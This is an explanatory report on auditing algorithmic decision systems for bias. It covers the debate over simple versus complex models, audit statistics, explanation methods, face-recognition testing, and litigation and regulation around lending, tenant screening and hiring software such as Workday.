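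These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, and they can disprove general rules. Rotterdam disproves the rule that outsiders cannot audit a complex model, and France disproves the rule that they can inspect a simple one. But the cases can't show how much harder complexity makes an audit on average, or how often secrecy prevents one. Rotterdam is included because it agreed to a request that dozens of other cities did not agree to. Amsterdam had worked hard on fairness before anyone asked to see its code, and the journalists thought this was why it was so willing to share. The models at agencies that refused may be worse or better than the ones examined here.

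## Whether complexity itself makes audits harder

To look at complexity alone, suppose every owner hands over the model, the decision records and the outcomes. Would an auditor still find a neural network harder to check than a points table?

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin's answer is yes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, bases the case for readable models on three main premises:

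1. On structured data, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
2. An explanation of a complex model is only an approximation of it.
3. People can find errors and bias more easily in a simple model.

Structured data here means tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, rather than photographs or text. If all three premises hold, a court that uses a complex model loses the ability to check it and gains almost nothing. Rudin, who has worked on applications in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

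Her definition of a black box also includes proprietary models that aren't complex, and her main example is COMPAS. The problems with COMPAS support her argument against secrecy more than her argument against complexity.

The premise that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones has good support for tabular data. The three-rule model matched COMPAS in Broward County, and in Rudin's project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the grid team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let them find faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

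Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared three complex and four simple types of model on two public problems. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that a county could inspect only a quarter of its houses, so they also measured how often the models were right about the cases they ranked in the top quarter:

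| | Best complex model | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students: top quarter correct | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: top quarter correct | 85% | 78% |

The complex model and the simpler one perform about equally on three of the four measures, but the complex model is seven percentage points better on the fourth. The data covered 21,613 houses, so a county that inspected a quarter of them would pick about 380 more of the right houses by using the complex model. Two models can have similar overall accuracy and still differ more on the cases an agency acts on.

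The premise fails for images, where Rudin concedes that neural networks brought major gains. Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports in the presentation *Face Recognition* that two commercial algorithms from 2014 could not match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. Developers had switched to neural networks in between. Nobody has a points table that recognises faces, so an agency that wants face recognition has to accept a complex model.

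### Counting approvals

The most basic measurement in a discrimination audit takes the same number of cases for any type of model. The auditor draws a random sample of n applications from each of two groups, runs them through the model, and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

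When both rates are near one half, each p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of two percentage points, n has to be 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 4,800 applications per group. Other targets need more or fewer:

| Approval rates near | Margin of error | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 770 |
| 50% | 2 points | 4,800 |
| 50% | 1 point | 19,200 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,730 |

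The formula contains only the two rates and the sample size, so the model's complexity doesn't affect the result. An auditor with a copy of the model and a file of old applications can score all 9,600 quickly. One who has to buy an ad or fill in a web form for each query may be unable to collect the same sample. Access therefore affects the time and money an audit takes far more than the type of model does.

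An auditor can measure the effect of a single input with fewer cases by running each application twice and changing only that input, as the journalists did with gender in Rotterdam. If the change alters the decision for 4% of applicants, about 380 pairs give a margin of error of two percentage points, because each applicant is compared with herself. This calculation doesn't depend on the type of model either.

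### When the company changes its model afterwards

A sample of this kind describes the model as it was on the day of the audit. The company might put a different one into use the next morning, and here the type of model does make a difference. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied this problem under these assumptions:

- The model answers yes or no, there is a finite list of possible applications, and the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to.
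- The auditor knows what type of model the company uses but sees only its answers to queries.
- After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to the audited applications. If those answers changed, the auditor could repeat the old queries and notice.

An auditor can gain a lot by choosing queries well when the model is very rigid. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible income levels. The auditor asks about the middle level. If the lender approves it, the cut-off is lower, so the auditor next asks about the middle of the lower half. Ten such queries find the exact cut-off, and the lender can't then change any decision without contradicting one of its ten answers.

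Now suppose the model can produce any pattern of decisions, such as approving one income level and refusing the next. The auditor can't infer the decisions at the other 999 levels from the decision at one, so they have to ask about every level to know how the model behaves.

Godinot and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The gap between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points, a range with a width of 2 if 100 points count as 1. For a model that can produce any pattern, the width of the range still open to the company after the audit is:

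width = 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

If the auditor checks 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the width is 1.8. If the audit finds that the model approves half of the people checked in each group, the company can still approve all the other men and refuse all the other women, which gives approval rates of 95% and 5%, or it can do the reverse. The formula depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, so no strategy for choosing them can do better than picking them at random.

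The theorem also applies to an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the company uses, because that auditor has to allow for every possible pattern. Secrecy can therefore cancel the advantage of a simple model. If a company won't disclose that its model is a points table, the model is as hard to pin down by queries as the most flexible network.

Real models fall between the two extremes. The researchers trained four kinds, from linear models to boosted trees, with 500 settings on three public datasets, and checked a random 10% of the cases in each. On the two larger datasets, linear models left the company very little room to change its decisions. On the smallest, which had only 395 students, even linear models were flexible enough to leave some room. The most flexible models left nearly the full range open on two of the datasets.

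On the two larger datasets, the settings that produced the best predictions on new cases also produced models that were easy to audit, so an honest company would usually choose those settings. But a dishonest company could choose a much more flexible version of the model and, in most of the tests, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company with a fully flexible model could widen a gap after an audit of limited size. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the audited model approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 10 points. The company could widen the gap by approving the 200 refused men and refusing the 250 approved women, which makes 450 decisions it would like to change. For equal groups, their formula is:

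largest increase in the gap = (450 − number audited) / 500

If an auditor checks 100 of those 450 people, the company can still widen the gap by 70 points, to 80. If the auditor checks 300, the gap can still reach 40. These figures assume that the auditor picks only people whose decisions the company would want to change. A random 100 of the 1,000 applicants would include about 45 of those 450, and the gap could reach 91 points. Choosing whom to check carefully helps here because the formula counts only changes that widen the gap, whereas Godinot and colleagues counted changes in both directions. In tests with logistic regressions and neural networks, the companies had fewer options than the formula allows, because neither type of model can produce every pattern of decisions.

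A company can also cheat during the audit by recognising the auditor's queries and answering them with a fairer model. It could do this as easily with a points table as with a network. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proposed that auditors collect their own cases with known correct answers. A company that has altered its answers to look fair may get suspiciously many of these cases wrong. The auditor has to keep the cases private, because a company that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

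Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than query access or some form of certificate from the company. A copy of the approved model would help a lot, because the auditor could compare it with the model in use and detect any change without understanding how either one works.

### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Even an auditor with a copy may want to know why the model refused a particular person. With a points table, the lines on the card are the answer. For complex models, many companies use SHAP or LIME, two methods that assign part of a score to each input. An invented model with two inputs shows what they calculate. It predicts the risk that a borrower will default:

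| Late payment | High debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

Ann has a late payment and high debt, so her risk is 60%. SHAP starts from a reference applicant, here someone with neither problem, and adds Ann's facts one at a time. If the late payment comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and the debt then raises it to 60%. If the debt comes first, it adds 20 points and the late payment adds 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

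- Late payment: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points
- High debt: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

The two parts add up to the 50 points that separate Ann from the reference applicant. In practice, the software usually averages over many reference applicants. With 20 inputs, more than a million combinations of facts are possible, so the software often has to estimate the result or use a shortcut.

LIME makes altered copies of Ann's application, runs them through the model, and fits a small regression to the answers. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Suppose the original counts fully, copies with one change count half, and the copy with two changes counts a fifth. The regression that fits best is then:

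risk = 24 × late payment + 34 × high debt

It puts Ann's risk at 58%, which is close, but it puts the risk of someone with neither problem at 0%, while the model gives 10%. Weighting the copies differently would also change the 24 and 34.

If Ann's late payment were removed from her record, her risk would fall 30 points, from 60% to 30%. But SHAP attributes 20 points to the late payment, and LIME attributes 24. Both calculations are correct. In this model, a late payment raises risk more for someone with high debt, and a single number per input can't show that. Such explanations can mislead anyone who takes them as a description of how the model works.

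This supports Rudin's second premise. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. It can also match the model's output for the wrong reason, as may have happened when ProPublica's regression attributed the COMPAS scores partly to race.

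The premise matters most for people who receive only the explanation, such as rejected loan applicants. An auditor who can run the model can delete the late payment from Ann's application and see how the predicted risk changes, without relying on SHAP or LIME.

### Finding mistakes by reading

An auditor who runs a model learns only about what they think to test. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was probably true in the hospital records, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, it might have withheld the care that had kept patients with asthma alive.

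Testing the model against the records would not have exposed this error, because its prediction matched them. A doctor reading an interpretable model would notice the minus sign next to asthma at once. With a neural network, the doctor could add asthma to a patient's inputs and see the predicted risk fall, but would first have to think of testing asthma. This case is the best evidence for Rudin's third premise, because reading the model reveals a dangerous error that outcome data alone would miss.

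Software can test each input in turn, so an auditor doesn't need to guess which one is at fault. But in a complex model, the effect of one input may depend on another. Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, not counting groups of three. A computer could test the pairs, but someone who knows the subject would still have to decide which results were faults.

Reading a simple model is less reliable than the asthma example suggests, at least for non-experts. Bell and colleagues tested 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant used one simple model (a linear regression or a decision tree) and one complex model (a random forest, which is a large collection of trees, with or without SHAP). They had to predict each model's output for a student or a house and name the model's most important input.

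The researchers found no significant difference between the simple and complex models on either task, and participants rated the simple ones as more confusing. Many who saw the decision tree picked the question at the top as the most important input, even when it wasn't. This was partly due to the task, because some participants thought they had to name the most important input for that one student or house. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on the survey.

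In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors published larger experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, whose weights only some of them could see. Those who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants.

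Both studies are about people who use a model to make a decision. Auditors have more time and training, and they read the weights to find faults. The results are therefore weak evidence against Rudin's view about auditors, but better evidence against expecting a loan officer or a judge to catch a model's mistakes because its weights are shown on the screen.

### Face recognition

Face recognition shows how far auditors can get with a neural network they can't read. The software converts each photograph into a long list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the software reports that both photographs show the same person.

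In the best-known early audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on a related task, labelling a face as male or female. They first checked two existing sets of test photographs, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A product could do well on such a set while failing most people with darker skin. They therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by gender and skin type.

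The products mislabelled up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The auditors needed only query access and a well-chosen set of photographs.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after the three companies had updated their products, which they did within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse:

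| | All faces | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

This suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies to act. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, and they may have been improving too. But the three companies corrected much of the problem in their networks, and outsiders could confirm this by repeating the test.

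NIST does this on a far larger scale. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps from them. Grother calls the tests "black box" and lists protecting developers' intellectual property among their features. The December 2019 report covered 189 algorithms, according to Privacy SOS, and NIST announced that most it tested performed differently for different demographic groups. In searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, the software wrongly matched African American women more often than others. Some algorithms did not have this problem, and *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) quotes NIST's finding that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

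Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* says the NIST report advised caution in drawing conclusions from studies such as Buolamwini's. One good reason is that software can mislabel a woman as a man and still recognise her correctly in another photograph. So an audit of one task doesn't carry over to another, even when both use neural networks on faces.

By June 2026, NIST's position had changed little. Grother said that the rate of false matches, where the software mistakes two people for one, still varies by group for most of the algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests. In one algorithm from 2023, it ranged from about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 to 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, a more than 200-fold difference. The advice to buyers is to know their algorithm and avoid those with large differences between groups. Newer software may be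 more even, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups were shrinking in the latest programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph.

The tests are less informative about causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good, which can happen when the training data contain too few people from a group. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms make few false matches among Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. To confirm it for a particular product, an auditor would need to know whose faces the developer used for training, and the network's weights don't list them.

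NIST also tests the algorithm apart from the rest of the deployed system. Grother gives a simplified example of a camera that checks passers-by against a database. The database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If 1,000 people from each group walked past and none was in the database, the camera would produce about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. The same algorithm would give different results with another database or in another neighbourhood.

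The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, which produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that these errors were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

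In police investigations, the software often returns a fixed number of candidates, however poor the matches are. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and an officer has to reject them all. As of March 2026, the federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

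## Lending, tenant screening and hiring software, 2019 to 2026

Unlike face recognition, lending can be done with a scorecard, which is a table of points, and many lenders still use one. FICO builds its main credit scores as scorecards. VantageScore, the score owned by the three national credit bureaus, began using machine learning in 2017 to design its scorecards for people with little recent credit history, but the product is still a set of scorecards. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that financial institutions often prefer algorithms simple enough for their own staff to work with, although the evidence cited is a 2022 study of banks and their supervisors.

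The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, reported in November 2024 that 75% of the firms they surveyed used AI. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. These figures include fraud detection and customer service, so they don't measure how many loan applicants are assessed by a complex model.

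Some lenders have replaced simple models with more complex ones. Upstart, an online lending platform, started with a logistic regression in 2014 and had moved to machine learning with more than 1,000 variables by the time it went public in 2020. Most applicants elsewhere are still assessed with simple models, so lending to them would be auditable if simple models were enough.

### The Apple Card inquiry

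In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

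The department obtained the bank's policies and its underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women. Goldman could identify the reasons, such as income, debts and missed payments, for the decisions that customers had complained about. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

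The bank could explain decisions that its customer service staff could not. The department criticised this lack of transparency but did not publish the data or the model, so outsiders cannot repeat its analysis. Card issuers don't record applicants' sex, so any comparison of men and women has to estimate it. The department also said that the laws on credit scoring and discrimination needed modernising. A woman who ran a household on her husband's account may have little credit history of her own, and a lawful model can give her a lower score for that.

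### Upstart and the search for an alternative

Outsiders first tested Upstart by asking it for quotes. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, invented applicants who were identical except for their college. On a five-year, $30,000 loan, the graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than the graduate of New York University.

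The test showed that the college affected the price, but not how real Black applicants fared, since they differ from other applicants in many ways besides their college. To find out, the advocacy group, Upstart and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. Upstart supplied applicant data, and Relman Colfax estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. It found a gap in approvals for Black applicants large enough to justify a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

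The monitor found a candidate, but Upstart would not adopt it. They disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative may lose and still count as serving the same purpose. Invented figures show the difficulty:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.720 | 0.717 |

Suppose retraining the current model on different random samples of the same loans gives an AUC from 0.715 to 0.725. The alternative model's AUC falls inside that range, so the monitor would treat the two models as equally accurate. Upstart could answer that the alternative may still be slightly less accurate on average, and that even a slight loss is expensive across billions of dollars in loans. More data could narrow the range, but it would not determine how much accuracy a lender has to give up for a smaller gap. The monitor's final report,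 in March 2024, recorded an impasse, and there was no judge to resolve it because Upstart had agreed to the monitoring voluntarily.

Complexity did not prevent the search and may even have helped it, because flexible methods can produce many models that predict about equally well but differ in how they treat groups. When the Federal Reserve Board tried to improve its own scorecards in 2007, removing one characteristic at a time changed little.

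In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large lenders, reported on its examinations of credit card issuers, some of which used models with more than 1,000 inputs. Its examiners had used open-source software to build alternative models with smaller gaps and comparable accuracy. Unlike the Student Borrower Protection Center, they could demand the model and the applications.

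### Reasons from a complex model

Complexity causes more trouble when a lender has to explain a refusal. Lenders argued in the 1970s that a low score was reason enough, and the argument returned with machine learning. In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex their model is, and that not understanding it is no defence. In September 2023 it added that lenders may not simply pick the closest phrase from the government's sample form. For example, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops.

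The two documents interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation without creating a new duty, so lenders would have to give specific reasons even without them. They did not specify how a lender should choose those reasons. A lender with boosted trees may use SHAP, but the choice of reference applicant can change the list of reasons, as it did with the six-line scorecard, and the applicant cannot check that choice with either model.

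State officials found more serious faults than vague wording at Earnest, a student loan company. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement of $2.5 million over Earnest's lending models. The allegations included these:

- One model used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
- A rule automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and did not have at least a green card.
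- Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.
- Some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

A college's default rate is a single number that the federal government publishes, and the immigration rule can be stated in one line, so anyone who saw either in a list of inputs could have questioned it. Applicants did not have the list, but the attorney general could demand it. Because Earnest settled, no court tested the allegations.

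### European rulings on credit scores

European law starts from the individual's right to an explanation. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, scores people for banks, landlords and phone companies. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its formula secret. When another rejected borrower later challenged SCHUFA, it argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a score.

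The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Companies may make such decisions only under certain conditions, and the person affected can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The ruling depends on how lenders use a score, so it would apply equally to a points table and a neural network.

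In February 2025 the same court explained what that information must include. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain which of the customer's data it used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It could do this by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

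A company can tell a customer what would have changed her result, whatever type of model it uses. But this explanation doesn't show her whether the model treats women or immigrants worse.

Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers much. Some people learn only that a company used AI, while others get weights and formulas without being told how these relate to their own situation. Górski would also require a legal justification of why the lender was entitled to refuse. The European Union's new consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Górski points out that because of this separate right, the explanation clause in the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring.

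In 2025 SCHUFA responded to the criticism by announcing a simpler score based on 12 criteria. German borrowers would be able to add up the points and check the total themselves, which American borrowers still can't do with a FICO score.

### A tenant's score and an applicant's file

Landlords in the United States also buy scores that rate rental applicants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays part of the rent. She could show 16 years of on-time rent payments. The management company refused her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, and told her it did not accept appeals.

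In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Louis and other applicants alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by counting debts unrelated to rent and ignoring housing vouchers. In their complaint, they had to identify a practice, a gap between groups and a causal link without having the formula. In July 2023 a federal judge let the main claims proceed, although SafeRent argued that it made no housing decisions.

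The case ended in a settlement, which a court approved in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation validates the score. It did not admit wrongdoing. The strongest criticism was that the score left out an input, and the plaintiffs could identify that omission without seeing how SafeRent weighted the other inputs.

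In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's software produces consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law on credit bureaus. The software rates how well applicants match a job, and Eightfold sells it to employers. The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold collects information about people and sells assessments of them to employers, and that it did not give the notices the law requires. They do not have to prove that the software discriminates. If they win, applicants could see their files and dispute errors.

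They might still not see the ratings, because the exception that Congress made for credit scores in 1996 also covers other "risk scores or predictors", and Eightfold could argue that a match rating is one. The theory was still untested in October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed the suit among those that could expand software companies' liability.

### What Derek Mobley has to prove

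*Mobley v. Workday* is the largest of these disputes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections came outside business hours and within an hour of his application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

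The rejections were enough for a lawsuit but are weak evidence of bias. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that, according to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Among a million such people, nearly 400 would get no offers by luck alone. Real chances vary, so the actual number would be higher.

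The age claim requires the same three elements as Louis's case. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California identified the practice as Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

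Judge Lin distinguished this from software that only carries out an employer's instructions. If an employer told the program to sort applicants by age and interviewed only the younger ones, Workday would be no more responsible than a spreadsheet maker. The plaintiffs therefore have to separate the effect of Workday's AI from that of each employer's choices.

The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the case. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered, but Judge Lin did not accept the size of the group as a reason to withhold notice. She applied a low standard at that stage and expected to revisit the decision once both sides had exchanged evidence.

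### What discovery opened

In May 2025, discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) looked promising. Workday hosted the applications, could see which customers had turned on its AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's match score. Its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' personal data, except under a court order. The software might not store birth dates, but Judge Lin thought graduation years could often indicate age.

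A year later another judge on the case, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to get the data on demand, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The exception for court orders was not enough to establish that right. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the clause that gives each customer ownership of its content. The plaintiffs had also sent demands to some of the employers, who told them to ask Workday.

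Judge Beeler also refused to order disclosure of Workday's own tests for bias. Workday said the tests were confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had mentioned its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that this did not waive the protection. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm represents employers, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. A company that follows this advice can tell customers that it tests for bias without disclosing the results to the people it scores.

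Accounts of the data behind those tests differ. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, says that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. Both accounts could be right if the historical records were available and only lawyers' selection from them was confidential. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) says that Workday had also told the court it had no data on group membership for the records used to evaluate its models for bias.

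The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce, including the EEO-1 reports that the EEOC now proposes to abolish. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these reports may show whether the company knew of gaps between demographic groups.

Some of the missing evidence was the plaintiffs' own fault. Workday gave them a customer list in October 2025, but by mid-January they had not demanded records from any of those customers. Judge Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they seemed not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months. Plaintiffs need enough staff to pursue evidence, even when they have a legal right to it.

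### The motion to break up the group

In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed in the Workday case but struck out a new race-based theory, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can bring such claims. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

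On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decided whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

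Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That says little about rates, since most applications fail everywhere. But the two sets of employers would allow a useful test if the records included age. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Employers | Applicants under 40 who advanced | Applicants 40 or over who advanced | Gap |
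|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| Feature on | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

If the employers were otherwise alike, the feature would account for three of the six points. An auditor would need ages, decisions and a list of which employers had switched on which features. The employers may not be alike, so match scores would help confirm the cause. The weights would help explain an age gap once someone had found it, but after nearly four years of litigation nobody had measured one.

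### The audits New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish figures of this kind without a lawsuit. An employer that relies heavily enough on software to score or screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the software every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

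The auditor calculates an adverse impact ratio for each group. If the tool gives scores rather than selecting people, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's suit. The law sets no failing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with it, although other laws may forbid the practice.

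The rules allow data from several employers in one audit. That makes it easier to collect enough cases, but pooling can hide a gap. Suppose a tool screens people for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Management | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
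| Both | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Black applicants do worse in each job, but they seem to do better overall because more of them applied for the job that is easier to get. The published audit would give white applicants a ratio of 0.89 and Black applicants a ratio of 1.00. An auditor with the same records could find the problem in minutes by separating the jobs, but the law doesn't require auditors to separate them.

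Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found only 18 audits. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which employers use no such tool and which are ignoring the law.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the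 comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible enforcement priority. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for it. Examiners could no longer test the banks' models for disparate impact, although the models themselves did not change that month.

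In September 2025 the EEOC decided to close its pending investigations of disparate impact complaints. Workers can still sue, but they have to get an employer's records without an investigator who could demand them at no cost to the worker. The EEOC had backed Mobley in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would also require plaintiffs to show causation at the outset, which Mobley's lawyers had not been able to do after more than three years.

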